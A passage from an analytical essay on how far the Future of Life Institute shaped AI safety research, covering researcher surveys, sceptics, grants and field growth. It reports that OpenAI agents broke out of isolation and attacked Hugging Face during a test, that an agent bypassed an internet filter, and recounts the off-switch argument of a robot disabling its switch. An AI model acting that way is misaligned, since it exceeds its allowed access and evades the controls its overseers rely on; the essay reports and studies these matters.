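This was the closest that leaders of competing companies had come to following the Race Avoidance principle. But Anthropic and OpenAI had committed only to the evaluators, which each company can accept without falling behind. They had not agreed on how fast to go, which is the part of the plan that would end a race.

### Self-improving systems in 2025 and 2026

The principle on recursive self-improvement covers systems "designed to" improve themselves, which leaves a large gap. A company may build an AI system to write software for customers, then use it to write the software that trains the next version, so the system helps improve itself without having been designed to.

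Google DeepMind reported a small loop of this kind in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system used Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tested the results automatically and built on the best ones. One change made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. At 1% per round, halving the training time would take about 69 rounds, so this was a long way from an explosion. The companies' ambitions were much larger. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

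OpenAI said it had reached the first goal on time. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defined an intern as a system that can do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the exact numbers deserve caution. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

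The companies did have control measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists self-improvement among the dangers it tracks. If that danger reaches the highest level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But in the summer of 2025, FLI had outside experts grade seven AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company xAI, and none scored above a D for its planning to keep control of very advanced AI.

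In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, which showed that OpenAI's controls were not strict enough. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The agents were not improving themselves, but isolation is a basic safety measure for AI systems that can.

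OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks in August. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. These steps come close to what the guests at Asilomar approved, but OpenAI took them after its controls had failed.

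FLI has since gone further than the 2017 principles. The Common Good principle allows a company to build superintelligence if it does so for everyone's benefit. In 2025, FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bengio and Russell signed both documents. By mid-2026, more than 134,000 people had signed the statement, over 20 times as many as signed the Asilomar principles.

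## Did these events change what mainstream AI researchers thought?

Mainstream AI researchers became more supportive of safety research after 2015, but nobody has shown that FLI caused the change. In 2016, 47% of the researchers who answered the longest-running survey on the subject wanted society to prioritize safety research more. By 2022 the figure was 69%. FLI's conferences came at about the right time to explain part of that rise, but so did AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. The best-known researchers who came to fear superintelligence say progress in AI, rather than a conference, changed their minds.

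### What the claim would need

FLI's events could have made loss of control of AI a respectable subject, changed what researchers believed about the danger, or changed what they worked on. The subject could have become respectable without anyone's beliefs changing. A professor might stop laughing when a student brings up superintelligence but still think it is centuries away. Another might have worried about it for years but admitted it only after seeing Hinton's and Bengio's names on the 2015 open letter.

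To measure a change in belief, someone would have had to ask researchers the same questions before and after the events, and put them to similar researchers whom FLI had not reached:

effect of FLI = change among researchers it reached − change among similar researchers it did not reach

If support for safety research had risen from 40% to 60% in the first group and from 40% to 55% in the second, FLI would account for 5 points of the first group's rise, and causes that affected everyone, such as progress in AI, would account for the other 15. Nobody collected such figures. FLI polled the researchers in Puerto Rico only once, about when human-level AI might arrive.

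Even surveying attendees before and after the Puerto Rico conference would have had limits, because people who attend events about AI risk are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of this kind at Harvard. Before the event began, audience members put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a nearly identical question in 2023.

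### The nearest thing to a baseline

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 is the closest there is to a measurement of researchers' views from before FLI existed. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 answers. They asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity of machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The options ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which meant an existential catastrophe.

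On average, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 18%, but the groups differed widely. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave it 24%, while the 29 who replied among the 100 most cited authors in AI gave it 8%. This last group was the closest of the four to the mainstream, and its answers show that some eminent researchers took the danger seriously before FLI's first meeting.

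That 8% is a mean, while the 5% that researchers gave in 2016 is a median, so the two figures don't show that worry had fallen. If nine people answer 1% and one answers 71%, the mean is 8% and the median is 1%. Müller and Bostrom also didn't ask whether safety research deserved more priority, the question on which opinion later changed most.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a small research group that won one of FLI's smallest grants in 2015, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its leader, Katja Grace, ran the first survey in 2016, during the grant period. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

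| Survey | Invited | Replied | Wanted more priority for safety research | Median chance of the worst outcome | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 47% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 69% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 70% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 72% | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the first three surveys, the "worst outcome" in the table is a long-run effect that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2024 figure comes from a different question, about the chance that future AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That question also had a median of 5% in 2023, so the rise to 10% reflects a change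 in the answers rather than the change of question.

The 2016 survey went to people who had published at NIPS and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. Grace and her colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that respondents gave a median probability of 20% to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly right, and 29% thought it likely. These views were considerably more divided than the "overall skepticism" of the 2009 AAAI panel, but the two groups are hard to compare because the panel consisted of 25 senior people chosen by the society's president, while the survey covered 352 conference authors.

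The researchers also read an excerpt from a 2014 essay by Stuart Russell on why a capable system with slightly wrong goals would be dangerous. About 70% agreed that he had identified a real and at least moderately important problem. Only 5% put it among the most important problems in the field.

The answers on safety research also need careful reading, because AI Impacts asked about research meant to reduce the risks of AI, which includes making programs easier to understand or proving that software works. A respondent who wanted more of this research may have been thinking of driverless cars.

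### How far to trust the numbers

Critics of the survey series have mostly objected to who responds to it. According to the subheading of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the 2023 survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted that year took part, and the rate fell to 10% in 2024.

A low response rate can skew a survey's results if worried people are more likely to reply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey, states that 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If a third of the field held that view and replied at a rate of 15%, while everyone else replied at 7%, the overall response rate would be close to the actual 10%, and the worried group would make up about half of the respondents.

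Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such a large bias is unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit over the questions on extinction. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence against bias from sceptics who recognised AI Impacts and deleted the email, and Grace acknowledges that she knows of a few.

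Survey results can depend more on how a question is worded than on who answers it. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but didn't give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations are made of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in 2023, and adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The exact dates are therefore unreliable, but AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical, so changes between its surveys are still informative.

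A rival survey reached a different conclusion. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". Its researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words, then read and sorted the replies by hand. According to Portfolio, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts objects that the survey had a response rate of only 4% and left out a fifth of the completed answers.

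The two results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of a disaster at 5% and still name a more immediate problem when asked what worries them. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities when they chose from a list in 2024. The spread of false information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of them, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

People worried about AI risk have also exaggerated the survey results. Aaron Scher of MIRI said on *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a programme on TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel, that the median researcher saw something like a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". The survey question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

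### When opinion moved

A fifth survey, conducted in 2019 between the first two AI Impacts surveys, helps date the change. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers how much priority AI safety should have. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they report that 68% wanted it to have more, compared with 47% in 2016. Their broad definition of AI safety included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which probably attracted some extra support. Still, the 21-point rise is too big to be explained by sampling error, since the margin of error in 2016 would have been about 10 points even if only 100 people had seen the question.

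Support for safety research therefore seems to have risen by about 20 points in three years and then by only 4 points in the next five. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, too late to explain the first rise. FLI held its Asilomar conference in January 2017, during the first rise, and the effects of the 2015 letter and grants could have continued into that period.

This is the best evidence in the surveys for FLI's influence, but other developments could plausibly explain it too. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Researchers were also showing that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, could make a neural network misidentify it. Any of these gave researchers a reason to want safer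 AI that had nothing to do with superintelligence.

Researchers' answers about superintelligence itself changed later. The date by which they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve years between 2022 and 2023. Their median chance of an extremely bad outcome didn't change in that time. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives it as 5%, "the same as it was in 2016". If FLI had persuaded many researchers that AI could end civilisation, this figure should have risen. It had doubled only by the end of 2024, after researchers had been using ChatGPT and its successors for two years.

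The surveys can't rule out an earlier effect, because AI Impacts sent out the first one in the spring of 2016, after Bostrom's book, the open letter and the grants, and about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. If FLI's letter changed minds in 2015, the 47% figure already includes that change.

The people surveyed changed as well. NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS, accepted about 400 papers in 2015 and over 3,200 in 2023. Most of the later authors were new, and many were still in school when FLI held its Puerto Rico conference. Average concern can rise because worried students enter the field, even if no professor changes their mind. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but this matters less because it found similar answers on existential risk in both sets.

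The meetings were also too small to change opinion much directly. At most 28 AI researchers went to Puerto Rico. Even if all of them were among the 1,634 people invited to take the 2016 survey, and all switched from opposing more safety research to supporting it, support in that group would have risen by only 1.7 percentage points. Any larger effect would have had to spread through the letter, the press, or attendees' students and colleagues.

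### What people who changed their minds credit

Hinton and Bengio are the most famous researchers to have changed their minds, and both signed the 2015 letter. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. The ability of large language models had surprised him. In 2026 he considered a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

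Bengio's case is more informative about FLI's influence because he took part in the 2017 Asilomar meeting and had heard the arguments in person from leading proponents. Yet he dates his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT came out. In 2023 he shortened his estimate for human-level AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. He explained in a later talk that people had expected AI in "decades or centuries, but it might be just in a few years".

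Bengio may have changed his mind faster because he already knew the arguments. He only had to revise his estimate of when capable AI would arrive, while a researcher who had never heard of the off-switch problem would also have had to recognize that such AI might be hard to control. But nobody can measure how much that familiarity helped, and he could have got it from Russell's and Bostrom's books without attending the conferences.

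FLI's own account from this period agrees with the researchers who changed their minds. An introductory text that Pressenza reposted says AI safety was suddenly in the headlines because AI had passed milestones that experts had thought were decades away, "making many experts take seriously the possibility of superintelligence in our lifetime". It mentions the Puerto Rico conference only as the place where researchers gave their forecasts. Tegmark later gave FLI more credit, and a section of the epilogue to *Life 3.0* is called "Mainstreaming AI Safety". As an organiser, he had an interest in that account, but he also saw more of the private conversations than anyone else who has written about them.

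By 2025 some leading researchers held views that would have sounded extreme in 2009. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at companies. That difference suggests that seeing the newest systems in operation changes opinions more than attending a conference does, although companies that talk about superintelligence also tend to hire people who believe in it.

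### What the professional bodies did

There is better evidence that concern about AI's risks became more respectable, because leaders of the field's main societies discussed them publicly. Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president, attended the Puerto Rico conference, and that same month he and Eric Horvitz wrote a statement on the benefits and risks of AI. They published a longer version in October 2015 as *Rise of Concerns about AI* in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the largest society for computer scientists.

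They listed five kinds of risk: software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, the difficulty of sharing control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and inequality. Their example of a system following instructions too literally was a car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, which FLI also used. They doubted that an intelligence explosion could go on without limit, for much the same reason as Selman, but allowed that systems able to redesign themselves might make large jumps in ability. They described doomsday scenarios as closer to science fiction than to fact.

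Dietterich and Horvitz had therefore brought the subject into the profession's own magazine without accepting FLI's greatest fear. Horvitz had reached a similar position before the Puerto Rico conference, since the Stanford study he set up in 2014 already included loss of control. There is more evidence that the events influenced Dietterich. In February 2016 he devoted his presidential address at AAAI's annual conference to robust AI, including how a system should cope with things its designers had never thought of, the problem FLI was paying him to study. He could have chosen any subject, and a president's address reaches far more researchers than a closed meeting.

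Francesca Rossi, who helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, made similar use of her position as president of IJCAI. During her presidency, FLI released its letter against autonomous weapons at IJCAI's July 2015 conference in Buenos Aires. In 2018 AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery started an annual conference on AI, ethics and society, and Rossi and Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, were among the chairs of the first one. Researchers could now publish on these subjects at an event run by the two main societies.

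Rossi later became president of AAAI and set up a panel on the future of AI research, which reported in March 2025, sixteen years after the panel Horvitz had commissioned as president. Safety had become an ordinary topic at AAAI, and the new report had chapters on ethics and safety and on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of the 475 people who answered the panel's survey, mostly academics, about three quarters thought that simply scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The people most worried about AI wanted to halt AGI research until there was a way to make it fully safe, but 70% of respondents opposed this.

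FLI can claim some credit for this, because it brought the heads of both societies together with the people who had been warning about AI. But Rossi and Dietterich were probably already interested in the subject, since they agreed to come, and Rossi agreed to organise, before the conference could have persuaded them.

### The dissenters

Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni all spoke at Asilomar in 2017 and remained sceptics, which suggests the meetings had limited influence.

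Ng made his best-known argument in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody could do useful work on the problem because people had not yet landed on the planet. Russell replied that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Unlike Ng's comparison, Russell's assumes that AI companies are trying to build human-level AI. Several now state this as their goal, which supports Russell on that point.

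Ng developed a better argument in 2024, during a dispute over a California AI safety bill. He wrote that safety is a property of applications, not of the underlying technology. He compared the technology to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb and can't itself be made safe in every use. The comparison works for misuse, but it fits badly with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents caused harm during the company's own tests, before anyone had built an application with them. In 2025 Ng was still telling young company founders that AGI was overhyped.

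LeCun denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people want power because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such history. In an online exchange that followed, Russell answered with the off-switch problem, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off and the coffee is worth 100 points, disabling the switch is worth 1 point, so the robot has a reason to do it even without any desire for power.

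LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would build the robot without a safeguard in its goal, such as a penalty for interfering with people. In the example, any penalty above 1 point would be enough. Russell doubted that engineers could list every harmful shortcut in advance, and has compared the task to writing a tax code without loopholes, which governments have attempted for centuries. They disagree about how hard it is to write down good goals. LeCun expects people to improve the safeguards as the machines improve, as they did with jet engines. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and still thinks people exaggerate the danger of an AI takeover. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control the information people receive.

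Etzioni tried to settle the matter by polling his colleagues. In 2016 he thought that Bostrom had relied on unrepresentative groups, so he wrote to 193 Fellows of AAAI, who are elected for their contributions to the field. Eighty replied, among them Hinton. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it:

- within 10 years: nobody
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
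- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Three quarters of the Fellows thought it would arrive eventually. The poll also fits Müller and Bostrom's results better than Etzioni suggested. The most cited researchers they surveyed gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and anyone who believed that in 2016 would have ticked "more than 25 years" for superintelligence.

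Etzioni's poll did weaken the claim that FLI had changed how soon the field's senior members expected superintelligence. The Fellows he polled were as eminent a group as anyone had surveyed, and a year and a half after Puerto Rico almost none of them expected it before 2041. In 2020 Etzioni proposed a list of warning signs that human-level AI was approaching, such as programs that could choose their own learning problems, and said people should wait for them before worrying. He has since focused more on fake images and videos in politics, and in 2024 he founded a non-profit to detect them.

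Newer sceptics have raised different objections. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that predictions of extinction are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI system would struggle to make a deadly virus, because a design alone is not enough and every step and temperature has to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a clever enough system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work, but this does not answer Xing's point that the work usually fails.

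Small, non-random polls in late 2026 found researchers still split. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and some refused to guess. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of the 103 researchers polled found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8% found it not at all plausible.

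### What researchers chose to work on

Most researchers in the 2016 survey thought the problem Russell described was real, but most also thought other work should come first. AI Impacts asked them how valuable it was to work on his problem at that time, compared with other problems in AI. About 63% answered that it was less valuable or much less valuable, and only 8% that it was more valuable.

Grants could draw a few researchers into safety work when arguments had not persuaded them. The clearest case among senior researchers is Dietterich, who began working on how AI systems handle unfamiliar objects with an FLI grant. But GiveWell thought in 2015 that some of the grant winners would fairly likely have found funding elsewhere.

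AI Impacts found that by 2023 a third of researchers wanted society to give safety research "much more" priority, more than double the share in 2016. Wanting the whole field to change is easier than changing one's own research. A doctoral student who wanted to move into safety needed a supervisor, a salary and somewhere to publish.

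## How much of the academic AI safety field grew from these events?

A modest part of the academic AI safety field grew from FLI's events. MIRI and FHI had worked out many of the field's central ideas before 2015, Open Philanthropy paid for far more of the research that followed, and the numbers of researchers and papers rose fastest after 2020. FLI's clearest contribution was paying professors and doctoral students to work on AI safety in 2015, when few other funders would. Several of those researchers became leading figures.

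People close to the events make stronger claims. Tegmark has said that Musk's giving "kickstarted" the field. FLI's press release of July 2015 called the grant programme "first-of-its-kind", and Kumar put "jump-starts" in the headline. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, called the Puerto Rico conference "a landmark event", though he worked at CSER, which had helped to organise it. GiveWell made the most careful claim, that FLI ran the first formal request for proposals in the field. That is probably true, but the field could have existed before then.

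Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, explain how funders in this area think about credit. If Alice wins a grant, its effect is how much further her line of research gets than it would have without her. If ten other teams are already working on it, the difference may be small. FLI's share of the credit therefore depends on who was working on AI safety before 2015, what the grant winners did next, and who else would have funded them.

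### Before 2015

Worry about AI safety is much older than FLI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more efficient.

Most accounts trace the modern field to MIRI, which turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005, and FHI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* credits Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with persuading many of today's prominent researchers to join. According to Campos and Schiff, MIRI and FHI wrote most of the early influential articles, and safety researchers still use their terms, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins its history with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

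MIRI and FHI had ideas but little standing among AI researchers. Campos and Schiff note that only a minority of the two organizations' members had a background in technical AI research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

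FLI had set out to remove that suspicion. If Krueger is right, it had only partly succeeded by 2017.

### Centres and workshops

Belfield lists eight groups that started between December 2014 and November 2017 to study or shape AI's effects on society. Several show no obvious influence from FLI. The group organising workshops on fairness and accountability in machine learning started a month before the Puerto Rico conference, and the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute grew out of concern about bias and power. Two other groups on the list have closer links to FLI.

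The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge in October 2016, with Huw Price as academic director. Stuart Russell, Murray Shanahan and Nick Bostrom led or supported work at partner universities. All four had attended the Puerto Rico conference, but they could probably have set up the centre without it. Price had already co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Bostrom had run FHI for a decade, and the Leverhulme Trust paid for the new centre. CSER reported that FLI invited the new centre's people to Asilomar three months after the centre opened.

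Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.5 million, 16 times Russell's FLI grant and about four fifths of the total FLI had recommended for all 37 teams. Berkeley also named the Leverhulme Trust and FLI as funders in its announcement.

FLI may have helped CHAI more by introducing Open Philanthropy to the subject. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Howie Lempel, appears in FLI's group photograph from Puerto Rico, taken two months before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. Open Philanthropy's staff also read proposals for FLI's grant competition, so they knew Russell's plans long before they funded his centre. However, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had written about MIRI's work as early as 2012, and Russell was too eminent to need an introduction. FLI probably sped up a relationship that would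 have formed anyway.

The links are easier to document for workshops at the main AI conferences. In June 2016 six researchers organised a workshop at ICML called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Three of them had 2015 grants: Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang of Stanford and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. A fourth, Jacob Steinhardt, was Liang's doctoral student and had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and the other two worked at MIRI. In 2019 Weller and FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna were among the organisers of a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR. CSER's Ó hÉigeartaigh helped organise a workshop at AAAI the same year.

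By 2021 such workshops were held regularly at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), although the field still had no independent conference. Russell later helped fill that gap as head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

In 2016, a student who wanted to publish on AI safety could send work to people FLI had funded. MIRI and a few interested professors might still have organised workshops without FLI, but fewer of their colleagues would have had time and money for the subject.

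### Where the grant winners went

The table follows nine of the 2015 winners and three students who worked with winners or on closely related projects.

| Person | Connection to the grants | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Value alignment | Founded CHAI |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Russell's doctoral student | Professor at MIT, with a research group on alignment |
| Paul Christiano | Oversight of AI systems | Founded the Alignment Research Center, then became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
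| Owain Evans | Inferring people's goals | Directs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group |
| Percy Liang | Detecting when AI systems fail | Directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Liang's doctoral student | Professor at Berkeley and co-founder of Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI models |
| Vincent Conitzer | Ethical decisions by machines | Directs a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon |
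| Katja Grace | Forecasting | Leads AI Impacts |
| Adrian Weller | AI agents that police one another | Research director in machine learning at Cambridge |
| David Parkes | Incentives for AI systems | Dean of engineering at Harvard |
| Stefano Ermon | Reliable probability estimates | Professor at Stanford and co-founder of Inception, which builds language models |
| Daniel Selsam | Wrote software with proofs, as a Stanford student | Works on training large models at OpenAI |

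Seven of the twelve have since worked mainly on safety, and Liang and Weller have worked on it part of the time. These twelve are better known than most winners, though, so the proportion would be lower among all winners.

Several of the seven were committed to AI safety before FLI paid them. Evans worked at Oxford with FHI, Grace already ran AI Impacts, and Christiano had been writing about how to control AI systems. FLI's grants helped them continue in a field they had already entered.

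Hadfield-Menell is a better example of what a grant can add. He did not have to apply for one, because Russell's grant supported work on the subject in the group where he was already studying. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with him, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. It is harder to tell whether these two would have found the subject anyway. Russell was enthusiastic about it with or without FLI, but a supervisor with money for a topic can also pay students to work on it.

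Some links are purely social. Sean Legassick of DeepMind was in Puerto Rico and in 2017 became co-leader of DeepMind Ethics & Society, a group on Belfield's list. DeepMind's founders were also there, but they had asked Google for an ethics board when they sold the company in 2014, so they were already interested in the subject before the conference.

### The money

FLI and Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $7 million over three years. That was about $2.3 million a year, more than MIRI spent in 2015, so the grants made a large difference to a very small field.

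FLI's grants soon became a minor part of AI safety funding. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had made $330 million in grants by 2023. FLI's first round was about 2% of that. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI alone was more than four times as large as the round. Open Philanthropy also lists six grants to FLI totalling $1,912,000, including $176,000 of general support in 2020.

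Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Transformer, which it funds, reported late that year that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. At that rate, it gives as much in less than a month as FLI's 2015 round did in total. Inflation of a little over a third during the decade barely affects the comparison.

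Governments now fund the field too. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists four possible funders for mathematicians: Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK institute. It does not list FLI, although FLI has run fellowships for doctoral students and in 2021 announced a $25 million grant programme funded by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. But Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

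Early grants can have more effect than their size suggests. Campos and Schiff describe how hard it was for the first funders to judge applicants without university programmes, specialist courses or proven successes to go by. FLI's competition gave later funders a list of people to approach, and Open Philanthropy could read even the rejected proposals. This information may have been more valuable to Open Philanthropy than the research it funded in the first round, though its staff could have found many of the same people through MIRI and FHI.

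### Counting the field

How fast the field grew depends on what counts as AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, found no authoritative journal, no single category in research databases and no accepted standard, so its staff wrote their own definition and tested it by labelling articles. Semafor reported that they deliberately made the definition broader than existential risk, and their articles cover gender bias, poisoned training data and explanations of what programs do.

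With this definition, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. If growth was steady, researchers published about 2,200 articles in 2017 and 9,100 in 2022. FLI's winners wrote about 36 peer-reviewed papers in their first year, and those papers would have been less than 2% of the 2017 total. AI safety as a whole was still only about 2% of AI research.

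Other counts are narrower:

| What was counted | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in AI safety, from AI Watch, an online database | Jobs and other roles, so one person can appear several times | 192 began in 2013, 257 in 2014, 359 in 2015, 627 in 2016, 931 in 2021 |
| Staff | Full-time workers at organisations known for safety work, estimated from websites and publications | About 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, including policy staff |
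| Conference papers | Safety papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | More than a hundredfold rise from 2019 to 2026 |

The AI Watch figures fit FLI's claim best. The number of new positions rose by 34% in 2014, 40% in 2015 and 75% in 2016. FLI's grants began in September 2015, so the timing is right. But OpenAI opened in December 2015, and CHAI, the Leverhulme Centre and Open Philanthropy's AI programme followed in 2016. One person can also account for many entries, as Christiano does with ten organisations. The grants could therefore explain only part of the 2016 jump.

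The staff estimates show the field growing slowly from 2010 to 2020 and rapidly afterwards. The figures for earlier years are shaky, because the person who made them assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. This gave about 50 technical researchers in 2015, but someone who was in the field then remembered 30 at most. The lower figure would mean that the field was even smaller when FLI started and grew even more afterwards.

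These dates support the view that deep learning's success would have produced the field anyway. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) places the field's formal beginnings in the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI systems. Once a hospital or a car maker depends on a neural network, it has a reason to pay for research on the network's mistakes, even if its staff don't know Bostrom's work. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* shows the biggest jump in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The share of safety papers at the three conferences also rose most between 2023 and 2024.

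This argument is convincing for research on reliability, fairness and security. It is less convincing for the off-switch problem or for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, because in 2015 no company had a product with those problems. People worked on them because someone had argued that they would matter later, and FLI was one of the few organisations willing to fund the work. By 2022, when companies needed ways to make chatbots follow instructions, Christiano and others had already worked on the problem for years. So deep learning probably explains the field's present size, while the older existential-risk groups and their funders explain many of the questions its researchers study.

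### OpenAI and the lawsuit

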